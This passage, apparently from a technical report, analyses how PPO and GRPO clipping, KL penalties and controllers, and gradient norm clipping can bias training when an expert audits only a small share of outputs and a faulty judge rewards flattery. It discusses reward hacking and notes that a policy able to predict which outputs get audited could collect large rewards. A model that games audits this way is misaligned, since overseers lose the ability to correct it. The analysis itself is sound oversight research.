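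Reward normalization might have restored the scale anyway. Romoff and colleagues took their PPO code from a library by Ilya Kostrikov. ICLR Blog Track lists a later version of that library among those that closely match OpenAI's code, in which Engstrom and colleagues found reward scaling. Romoff and colleagues do not report whether they used reward scaling or, if so, whether it came before or after the dropping. They mention Adam as a possible reason the reward predictor learned poorly from sparse rewards, but do not use it to explain the fall in PPO's own returns.

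The robots also had an easier task than an audited language model would. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so about 50 rewards remained in every episode even with 95% of them removed. At an audit rate of 5%, a language model that gets one verdict per response would receive no expert reward for 19 responses out of 20.

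## PPO's clip on the probability ratio

PPO reuses each batch for several updates because sampling new outputs for every update is slow. After the first update, the batch comes from an older policy than the one being trained. PPO's clip limits how far the policy can move using one batch. The clip acts on the probability ratio, so it can distort the effect of audits even if the trainer never clips or rescales a reward.

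### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the objective

L = E[ min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

Here w is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. The clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

The gradient of w · A is w · A · ∇ log π, the ordinary policy-gradient term multiplied by the ratio. The clipped term is constant outside the band, so its gradient there is zero. Which term applies depends on the sign of the advantage:

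| | Ratio above 1.2 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | no gradient | full gradient |
| Negative advantage | full gradient | no gradient |

If an output with a positive advantage has become more than 20% more probable, the minimum is 1.2 · A, and the output stops contributing to the update. If it has become less probable, the minimum is w · A, and its gradient still pushes its probability back up. For a negative advantage, an output that has lost more than 20% of its probability stops contributing, while one that has become more probable keeps its full gradient. Schulman and colleagues designed the rule to ignore a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

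On the first update on each batch, the current policy is the one that sampled the outputs, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The gradient for each output is then A · ∇ log π, as the expectation argument requires. A trainer that makes only one update per batch therefore never clips.

The clip only removes the gradient from later updates, so it can't prevent a single enormous step, like the one that made the worse of two good answers almost certain in the earlier example.

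### Ninety-nine small pushes and one large one

With small steps, an output with an advantage of 100 reaches a ratio of 1.2 about a hundred times sooner than an output with an advantage of 1. The clip stops both at that ratio, but the expectation argument holds only if each output's influence is proportional to its reward.

In this example, a batch has 100 flattering answers to different prompts, and the expert audited one of the answers. The 99 unaudited answers have an advantage of 0.1 each, or 9.9 in total, and the audited one has an advantage of −99.9. We assume that the first update lowers the audited answer's ratio below 0.8 and hardly changes the others. The table adds up the advantages that contribute over all the updates on this batch, ignoring small changes in w and ∇ log π.

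| Updates on the batch | 99 unaudited answers | Audited answer | Total with the clip | Total without the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.9 | −99.9 | −90 | −90 |
| 4 | +39.6 | −99.9 | −60.3 | −360 |
| 10 | +99 | −99.9 | −0.9 | −900 |
| 16 | +158.4 | −99.9 | +58.5 | −1,440 |

With 16 updates per batch, as in the Atari settings, the total favors flattery. The total changes sign when the audited answer is missing from more than about 90% of the updates. A lower learning rate would keep the audited answer's ratio in the band for longer.

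The calculation treats the prompts as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If the 99 small pushes make the model more flattering in general, they may raise the audited answer's ratio back above 0.8. Its gradient then returns at full strength, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it. The policy with one parameter is the other extreme, since all its flattering answers have the same ratio. Suppose it flatters half the time, each batch has 64 outputs, and the trainer always makes enough updates to reach the edge of the band. A batch with no audited flattering answer raises flattery to 60%, and a batch with one or more lowers it to 40%. Since 73% of batches contain none, the average share of flattering answers after one batch is about 54.5%, so training encourages flattery.

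The clip can also discard an audit before any update has used it. If earlier minibatches from the same batch have pushed a flattering answer's ratio down to 0.75, an expert's penalty on that answer contributes no gradient when its minibatch arrives. Praise for an answer whose ratio has already passed 1.2 is also lost.

PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio when it penalizes an output that has become more probable. If earlier minibatches have tripled a flattering answer's probability, its ratio is 3, and a penalty of −99.9 enters the gradient as about −300. The update goes in the right direction, since it undoes a change that made a bad answer more common, but a single audit can make it very large. Ratios this far from 1 will often occur when expert labels arrive late.

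For language models, PPO and GRPO usually compute a separate ratio for each token, so the cap on a whole response is looser than in these examples. If ten tokens each lose 20% of their probability, the probability of the whole response falls to about 11% of its former value. The tokens that turn an answer into flattery may also be the first to reach the clip's limit, and the penalty then applies only to tokens whose probabilities have barely changed.

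There is good reason to accept some of this distortion, because reusing batches without limiting how far the policy moves can leave it worse than a random one, even with ordinary rewards. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty for moving too far. The second average was negative because of one task, HalfCheetah, where the policy ended up much worse than a random one.

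### Training on random rewards

If the average policy gradient is zero, an unbiased method does not push the model in any direction on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on a reward with this property. They used GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by a coin flip. They also tried several other weak or wrong rewards. The table gives the gains on the MATH-500 benchmark for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics that scored 49.4% before training.

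| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | +29.1 |
| the most common of 64 answers that the untrained model gave | +27.1 |
| a particular incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| a coin flip | +21.4 |
| an answer in the requested box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Random rewards worked more slowly than the others and on fewer models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps, and by 4.9 points on AMC, another mathematics test. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

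GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalizes the responses that lose the coin flip. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, so are most of the penalized ones, so rewarding mostly correct answers would not by itself explain an improvement in accuracy.

Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance was 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%, and nothing changed when it was zero. The run at 0.1% closely resembles an audit scheme in which the expert's verdicts are rare and uninformative.

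*Spurious Rewards* (2025) removed the effect of PPO's clip, which GRPO inherits, in three ways to test whether the clip caused the improvement. One run disabled the clip in the code. Another raised the minibatch size to that of the whole batch, and a third reduced the batch, so that both made only one update per batch. None of the three matched the clipped run's steady improvement within 650 steps. Without the clip, runs with different random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Slides from a talk on the paper report little or no average improvement without clipping.

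The slides also give a calculation that explains how a clip could favor habits. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 · 1.2 = 1.02, which is above 1, so the clip never stops an upward push. Its lower limit is 0.68, where the clip does stop downward pushes. Random pushes that average zero before the clip therefore tend to raise the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 doesn't have this advantage, because the clip stops upward pushes at 0.012.

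Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 included Python code. The model couldn't run the code, but these answers were correct far more often than the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training, which supports the idea that more code led to better answers. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo2 models.

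In the flattery example, this asymmetry works against the expert. If a policy already flatters 85% of the time, the clip never blocks the judge's small rewards for flattery, but the expert's penalty has no further effect once the policy flatters less than 68% of the time.

### Disputes over the explanation

*Spurious Rewards* claims that random rewards moved the policy in a consistent direction and that this direction improved its answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) mainly concerns the second claim. It attributes the gains on MATH-500 to data contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data included the benchmark's problems. It tests this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random and incorrect rewards left it about the same or produced small, unstable gains.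 Inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this account. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than those for correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to memorized answers to particular layers of the network.

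The two accounts are compatible. Contamination could explain why a stronger habit raised the benchmark score, but not why random rewards strengthened the habit. For that, something in the training algorithm has to turn a signal that averages zero into a consistent push toward the habit.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the algorithms more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four methods. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient or something close to it, left performance roughly unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but damaged it with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO moved the policy towards whichever option it initially favoured, while REINFORCE did not. Oertell and colleagues blame "heuristics like clipping or normalization" without separating the two. These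 results make the gain of 21.4 points look less dependable and support the suspicion that the extra operations in PPO and GRPO move a policy when the true gradient is zero.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) challenges the clipping explanation most directly. It derives an upper bound on how much the clip can change the objective and concludes that the change provides no meaningful learning signal. It argues that clipping makes outputs more uniform, but that this alone doesn't improve them. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would be hard to attribute to contamination in Qwen.

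The bound doesn't fully settle the matter. Under random rewards, the unclipped part of the update averages zero, so even a small clipped part could dominate after hundreds of steps if it usually pointed the same way. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their original abstract, but their February 2026 revision names clipping bias as the explanation.

For audits, whether random rewards move the policy at all matters more than whether they improve mathematics scores. Both *Spurious Rewards* and the experiments by Oertell and colleagues found that they do move it, and Chen and colleagues accept that clipping changes how varied the outputs are. These experiments are good evidence that a zero average gradient doesn't guarantee a neutral result. But none of them used rewards of very different sizes, so they are poor evidence about how strongly a clip would distort a penalty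 of 100.

### DAPO's wider upper limit

*DAPO* keeps PPO's objective but sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, because the usual upper limit leaves the probability of rare tokens too little room to grow. The DAPO team describe groups of responses becoming nearly identical under the ordinary clip, in a passage that Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, quotes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

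Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, as DAPO does, lets an answer the expert praises gain 28% in probability instead of 20% before it stops contributing to the gradient, whether its advantage is 1 or 100. Penalties get no extra range, because they stop at the lower limit. In the one-parameter example with 64 outputs, batches without an audited flattering answer would now raise flattery to 64% instead of 60%, while batches with one would still lower it only to 40%. The average share of flattery after one batch rises to about 57%. DAPO's change therefore worsens the mistraining wherever the judge gives many small rewards and the expert mostly finds faults.

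### CISPO's clipped weights

The report on the language model *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO). Instead of dropping outputs whose ratio leaves the band, CISPO limits the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight:

gradient = clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A · ∇ log π

In CISPO, the advantage remains an ordinary multiplier, and no token loses its gradient. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a method for combining several rewards, relies on this property when it multiplies each group's advantages by a constant, and shows that the CISPO gradient is multiplied by the same constant. The factor of 1/p would also pass through this step unchanged, unless the trainer's normalization has already removed it.

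Some bias remains because the weights are not the true ratios. Suppose the weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Among the 100 flattering answers, the worst case is a weight of 1.2 on each of the 99 unaudited ones and 0.8 on the audited one. The total is then 9.9 · 1.2 − 99.9 · 0.8, or about −68 instead of −90, so training still discourages flattery at every update.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CISPO as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A further drawback for audits is that the audited answer keeps contributing close to its full −99.9 at each of 16 updates, however far the policy has already moved. CISPO limits the weight but not the size of the advantage, so the developer has to prevent oversized steps another way, most simply with a lower learning rate or fewer updates per batch.

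In the MiniMax team's tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. Those runs used ordinary mathematics rewards, so they support CISPO as a general training method but don't test it on rare, large advantages.

The same textbook mentions a relative of CISPO called tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which gives positive rewards a weight of 1 and weights negative rewards by the probability ratio, limited to between 0 and 1. An expert's penalty would shrink in proportion as the response became less probable, instead of vanishing when the ratio reached 0.8. Its weight would also never exceed 1, whereas PPO sets no upper limit on the weight of penalties.

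### GSPO's ratio for a whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the response. It is the geometric mean of the T token ratios:

s = (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T)^(1/T)

GSPO then applies PPO's minimum and clip to s. Because s is a geometric mean, it stays close to 1 even when the probabilities of a few tokens change a lot. If the probabilities of 20 tokens in a 1,000-token response halve and the rest stay the same, s is about 0.986. GSPO therefore needs a much narrower clipping range than GRPO. According to the GSPO paper, the usual ranges differ by an order of magnitude.

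This choice applies the clip to the whole response, which is also what the expert judges, but it doesn't make influence proportional to reward again. Once s leaves the band on the side that the advantage favors, the entire response drops out of the update. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this because it also drops tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed. In the example, a band of 0.2 would keep the expert's penalty, while a band of 0.01 would remove it from all 1,000 tokens at once.

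The gradient formula in *HISPO* (2026) also shows that GSPO averages over a response's tokens, so it keeps the length bias that Dr. GRPO removes.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two GSPO training runs of a 30-billion-parameter model, one with the ratio as a weight and one without. Both runs kept the clip, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that GSPO's benefit comes from the clip restraining the policy. If so, a developer who removes the clip for the sake of the audits can't expect to keep all of GSPO's stability.

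### What recent training runs use

GSPO and CISPO both came from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that token ratios are unstable in such models and can add a lot of noise to the gradient. Research from September 2026 uses both methods. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of tasks, uses GSPO at every stage, and *CorrGRPO* includes a comparison of models trained with CISPO.

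Even under the same method, how often the clip discards an audit depends heavily on the number of updates per batch, the learning rate and the width of the band. A training program can record the share of audited outputs whose gradient is zero at each update, separately for praise and penalties. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training on uninformative rewards as a control, which also applies to audits. A developer can replace the expert's verdicts with random ones, keep their sizes and the audit rate, leave out the judge score, and repeat the run with several seeds. If the policy still drifts in the same direction, the verdicts can't be the cause.

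## KL penalties and controllers that adjust them

PPO's clip limits how far a policy moves on one batch, but many small moves can still take it a long way from where it started. A KL penalty limits the total distance. The trainer keeps a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and subtracts a cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities depart from the reference's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

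KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

averaged over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

### What a fixed penalty optimizes

With a penalty of strength β, the trainer maximizes J − β · KL(π, π_ref) instead of J. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(m / β)

Here m is the average reward for output y. Maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing the policy's divergence from π* (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*).

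The exponential applies to the average reward, so random audits and full checking have the same optimum. Exponential sample weights were harmful because they applied the exponential to each sampled reward separately. Suppose the reference policy flatters half the time and β is 0.1. With the judge alone, m is 0.1 for flattery and the best policy flatters 73% of the time. With audits or full checking, m is −0.9 and the best policy flatters 0.012% of the time.

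A strong penalty can still preserve a fault in the reference model. If the reference flatters 95% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy flatters 76% of the time despite the expert's verdicts. But an expert who checked everything would get the same result, so a fixed penalty doesn't bias the audits. Bias can enter through the way the trainer combines the penalty with the reward, adjusts β or estimates the KL divergence.

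### A penalty in every batch

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, replacing r with r − β log(π/π_ref). Token-level code spreads this penalty over the response. In the *Logic-RL* (2025) formula, every token has its own KL penalty, while the outcome reward is added only at the last token. Every batch therefore contains KL penalties, even though most small batches contain no audited fault.

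Whitening makes this imbalance much worse. Suppose that half of the outputs in each batch of 64 are flattering, the audit rate is 1%, and only the expert gives rewards. Suppose also that the KL penalties have a standard deviation of 0.01 across responses. In the 73% of batches without an audited flattering answer, only the penalties vary, so whitening multiplies them by 100. In a batch with one such answer, whitening divides everything by 12.4. Averaged over many batches, whitening increases the penalty's weight relative to the expert's verdicts about a thousandfold. Adding a judge score reduces the effect because it adds some variation to the batches without an audited flattering answer, but whitening still multiplies the penalties in those batches by about 20.

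GRPO avoids this by adding the KL term to the loss, outside the advantages, but dividing by the group's standard deviation still shrinks the expert's contribution. When all rewards come from audits and have the same size, an audit rate of 1% makes the average gradient about 1/38 as long. The KL term keeps its full strength, so a β of 0.01 acts like 0.38. A higher learning rate alone can't fix this because it enlarges both terms equally. The developer has to lower β as well, or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

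### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

eₜ = clip( (KLₜ − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

The controller raises β when the policy is too far from the reference and lowers it when the policy is too close. Since the error eₜ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, β changes by at most 2% per batch.

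Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, and the policy is at the target with β = 0.1. One audited output then causes an oversized step that doubles the KL divergence to 16 nats. For simplicity, suppose the divergence then falls by 0.2 nats per batch.

| Batch after the jump | KL divergence in nats | Error eₜ | β after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | +0.2 | 0.102 |
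| 10 | 14.2 | +0.2 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 12.2 | +0.2 | 0.149 |
| 33 | 9.6 | +0.2 | 0.192 |
| 41 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.206 |

Because of the clip, a jump that disappeared after one batch would raise β by only 2%. But this jump lasts, and β has doubled by the time the policy is back at its target. Before β returns to 0.1, the policy spends at least 36 more batches closer to the reference than the developer wanted. Meanwhile, the higher β restrains every update, including corrections from later audits. On a prompt where the reference flatters half the time, it raises the optimal share of flattery from 0.012% to about 1.3%.

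The controller adds no bias within a single step. It computes β from earlier batches, so the current coin flips can't affect β, and the step's gradient estimate is unbiased for the objective with that β.

The effects of changes in β don't average out over a run, because the optimum is a curved function of β. If β spends half its time at 0.1 and half at 0.2, and the policy has time to adapt each time, flattery averages about 0.56%. A constant β of 0.15 would give 0.25%. The timing of the changes also matters, because when an audit pushes the policy away from a flattering reference, β rises and pulls the policy back towards flattery. The controller restrains the judge in the same way if the judge's rewards cause the drift, but the two effects need not be equal. Full checking would produce fewer sudden jumps, so β would change differently over the run.

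Adaptive KL controllers can also cause problems with ordinary rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that, when PPO used an adaptive controller, reward began to fall halfway through training because the policy had moved so far from the reference policy that the KL term dominated. Keeping the penalty coefficient β constant, or setting its schedule before training, prevents audit results from changing it.

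A more recent controller, in *fg-expo* (2026), sets the penalty's strength from the batch's mean accuracy and loosens it when the model is failing. If a developer estimated that accuracy from scaled audit rewards, the estimate would be zero in most small batches and far too high in a few. The average strength would then differ from the strength at the true accuracy, because the controller's formula is nonlinear.

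### Three estimators and their gradients

Trainers estimate the KL divergence from samples because they can't sum over every possible response. The three common estimators, written here for a single output, give different gradients when used as part of the loss.

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log(π/π_ref) | correct | zero |
| K2 | ½ · (log(π/π_ref))² | biased | correct |
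| K3 | π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | correct | that of KL(π_ref, π) |

An estimator with the right average can have the wrong average gradient because the parameters affect the KL divergence in two ways. They change the value of the formula for a given output, and they change how often the policy produces that output. Automatic differentiation of the loss captures only the first effect. For K1 this leaves ∇ log π, which averages to zero, so the trainer adds noise but no penalty. Putting K1 in the reward captures the second effect, which for K1 is the whole average gradient.

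K3 used as a loss restrains the policy, but it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which Tang and Munos call incidental. They show that the best policy is then β · π_ref / (λ − m), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with β = 0.1 and a reference that flatters half the time, this policy flatters 5.2% of the time instead of 0.012%. Both formulas depend only on the average reward, so K3 has the same wrong optimum under audits as under full checking.

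Tang and Munos compared K3 as a loss with a correct gradient on language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the two methods gave similar tradeoffs between reward and KL divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two gradient directions nearly agree. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 made little progress. They also found that summing separate losses for each token misses each token's effect on later ones, and that including this effect sped up the imitation.

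An oversized step after an audit can take a policy into this second range. In the earlier example, one audit raised the worse of two good answers from 50% to more than 99%. If the reference gives each answer 50%, K3 as a loss pulls the policy back about 15 times as strongly as the correct gradient does. K3's gradient is wrong, but it would be more useful here because the expert can only see the better answer if the policy keeps producing it.

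Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, making one update per batch so that PPO's clipping had no effect. K1 in the loss was often unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K3 in the loss was stable, but K1 in the reward, the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient, performed better. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on the Qwen model by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. On the Llama model, it was better by 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

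These results favor unbiased gradients, but not all experiments agree. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), calculating the KL divergence exactly at each token was the most stable choice, although it ignores the effect on later tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found no measurable gain from including that effect. Both papers trained models to imitate a teacher, without rare audits. For diffusion language models, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only K2 trained stably.

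Audits complicate the choice, because K1 in the reward passes through the same clipping and whitening as the expert's verdicts. K2 in the loss avoids this, and its gradient is correct at each token as long as the current policy produced the outputs, but it leaves out the effect on later tokens. When a trainer reuses a batch, K2 becomes biased too, but generally less than K1 or K3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). That paper combines K3's value with K2's gradient. Another correction multiplies K3 by the probability ratio before differentiating. The ratio starts at 1, but its gradient there is ∇ log π, which supplies the part of the gradient that K3 lacks. Shah and colleagues credit this correction to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), and note that it too is unbiased only token by token.

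### Trainers that dropped the penalty

Several large training projects removed the KL penalty in 2025 instead of repairing the estimator. *DAPO* left it out because a model that learns long chains of reasoning is supposed to move far from its starting point. *Magistral* dropped it because the policy diverged substantially anyway and the reference model took too much computing power. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice, cites GLM-4.5 as another example, and reports no resulting instability or over-optimization. Shah and colleagues say that the Prime-RL library also seems to have removed its KL loss.

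Changing the KL estimator has not always reduced bias. *Logic-RL*, a smaller research project, replaced the KL penalty in its reward with GRPO's K3 loss, on the grounds that K3 is never negative and measures divergence more stably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a compilation of practical lessons, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the K3 gradient wrong and advises putting K1 in the reward until libraries add the probability-ratio correction.

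Dropping the penalty also removes its bias, but this may suit audit schemes less than it suited these projects. DAPO rewarded every answer according to whether it was correct, to avoid the reward hacking that can occur with learned reward models. A trainer with a faulty judge and rare audits has more reason than DAPO did to slow the policy's drift between audits. Even with ordinary rewards, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

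### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while their outputs are no better than that model's.

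The proof constructs such a policy. The policy matches the reference, except that it raises the total probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t. These outputs alone contribute at least c to the average reward. Suppose c = 10 and the reference has a 1/t³ chance of producing a reward above t. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The average reward still rises by about 10 or more, and almost every output is an ordinary one from the reference.

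Kwa and colleagues think that under heavy-tailed errors, a controller with a KL target, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, would probably also leave true quality near zero, the level their analysis assigns to the reference. They argue that once the average reward is large, a policy gains more by giving up quality and making its rare exploits more extreme. They found no clear sign of this danger in two open reward models, though they could not search every possible output. One model's scores looked light-tailed on random token sequences. The other's looked light-tailed on text generated by a language model but were ambiguous on random sequences.

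Scaled audit rewards are similar in that most are zero and a few are very large. The policy in the proof favors outputs according to their average reward, though, and a reward of 100 reflects the random choice to audit an output, not a high average. If the expert's verdicts lie between −1 and 1, no output averages more than 1, so no policy can average more than 1 from the audits. Individual rewards are also bounded, at ±100 for an audit rate of 1%, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

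This protection depends on the coin flip being unpredictable. If a policy could predict which outputs the expert would audit, it could raise their probability and collect average rewards near 100 with only a modest increase in KL divergence. The protection also covers only the expert's part of the reward. If a judge with heavy-tailed errors scores every output and the trainer adds the audit reward to that score, the judge's errors remain in the average. Li and colleagues' correction removes these errors from the average by replacing the judge's score on average, but an extreme judge score then produces an even more extreme correction whenever an audit occurs.

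## Gradient norm clipping

Most training programs also limit the length of the finished gradient. If g is the gradient for a batch and ‖g‖ is its length, or norm, over all the model's parameters, the trainer replaces g with

clip(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Gradient norm clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c and leaves the rest unchanged. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares it to a fuse in an electrical circuit and calls it almost standard in training large language models. According to *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026), researchers proposed clipping in 2012 and 2013 to stop gradients from exploding, and later used it to handle extreme noise and protect private data.

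### The average of clipped gradients

Clipping never changes the direction of a single gradient. It can still change the direction of an average, because it shortens the long gradients and leaves the short ones alone. Take the flattery example with one output per update, and suppose that ∇ log π has length 1. A flattering answer contributes +0.1 without an audit and −99.9 with one. At c = 1, the clip reduces the −99.9 to −1, so the average push towards flattery is

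0.99 · 0.1 + 0.01 · (−1) = 0.099 − 0.01 = +0.089

The true average gradient is −0.9. Its magnitude is less than c, so clipping the average would have left it unchanged, but the average of the clipped gradients has the opposite sign. That average has the correct sign only if c is above 9.9.

This has the same effect as clipping the reward at ±1 because ∇ log π has length 1 here. In general, limiting a single answer's gradient to length c limits the size of its reward to c divided by the length of ∇ log π, so the limit varies between answers. If ∇ log π has length 5, c has to exceed 49.5.

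Under full checking, this clip would again do no harm. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, prove more generally that clipping noise-free gradients can slow training but doesn't change where it ends up.

### A batch of 64 answers

Trainers usually average the gradients in a batch before clipping. In a batch of 64, averaging reduces a lone audited penalty's gradient from length 99.9 to 1.56, which makes the clip less severe. But the clip scales the whole averaged gradient by one factor, so it also shrinks every other answer's contribution.

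Suppose all 64 answers are flattering and respond to unrelated prompts, and their ∇ log π vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Without an audit, the batch gradient has length 0.1/√64 = 0.0125. Auditing one answer makes it 125 times as long. The table gives the average push along each answer's own ∇ log π.

| Threshold c | c as a multiple of the length without audits | Average push, random audits | Average push, full checking |
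|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2 | +0.040 | −0.2 |
| 0.0625 | 5 | +0.021 | −0.5 |
| 0.125 | 10 | −0.012 | −0.9 |
| 0.25 | 20 | −0.076 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 80 | −0.46 | −0.9 |
| none | | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Clipping gradients at five times their usual length makes training favor flattery, though a developer who watched only ordinary batches might think that threshold generous. About 53% of batches contain no audit, and these reward flattery at full strength. In a batch with one audit, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by 0.04, which reduces the effect of the expert's −99.9 to that of about −4. Answers on an unrelated task in the same batch would also lose 96% of their influence. Training on that task would slow by almost half, but its average direction would stay the same because the coin flips don't depend on those answers.

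With 1,024 answers, almost every batch contains several audits, so the clip shrinks nearly all batches by similar factors. A threshold of five times the usual length gives an average push of about −0.044, which has the right sign but a twentieth of the correct size.

Larger batches don't help if the program clips each answer's gradient before averaging. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) studies a training method that uses this order to limit how much the model can reveal about any one example. With c = 1, clipping in this order would give the same +0.089 as the one-output case at any batch size.

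### Heavy-tailed noise

The main theoretical argument for clipping concerns heavy-tailed noise, in which rare gradients are so large that they dominate the average. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) assumes a bound on the average of ‖ξ‖^α, where ξ is the difference between the sampled gradient and the true one. It calls the noise heavy-tailed if α is below 2, which allows the variance to be infinite. The paper's estimates of the variance settled for an image classifier, but for BERT, an early language model, they had not settled even as the sample size approached 10 million.

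Zhang and colleagues show that infinite-variance noise can keep plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along each noisy gradient estimate, from converging. Even for the function x²/2, the expected squared gradient is infinite for any step sizes chosen without looking at the gradients. With clipping, SGD converges at the best possible rate if the clipping thresholds suit the noise. In one of their theorems, the threshold rises throughout training.

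If the expert's verdicts are bounded, scaled audit rewards are bounded too, so strictly speaking they are not heavy-tailed, either in this sense or in the broader sense that Kwa and colleagues use.

The difference between finite and infinite variance may not matter much in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis also applies when the variance is finite but too large to be useful. For a verdict of size 1, the average of |S|^α is p^(1−α), so for any α above 1 it grows without limit as audits become rarer. A run with only a handful of audits won't average out their noise.

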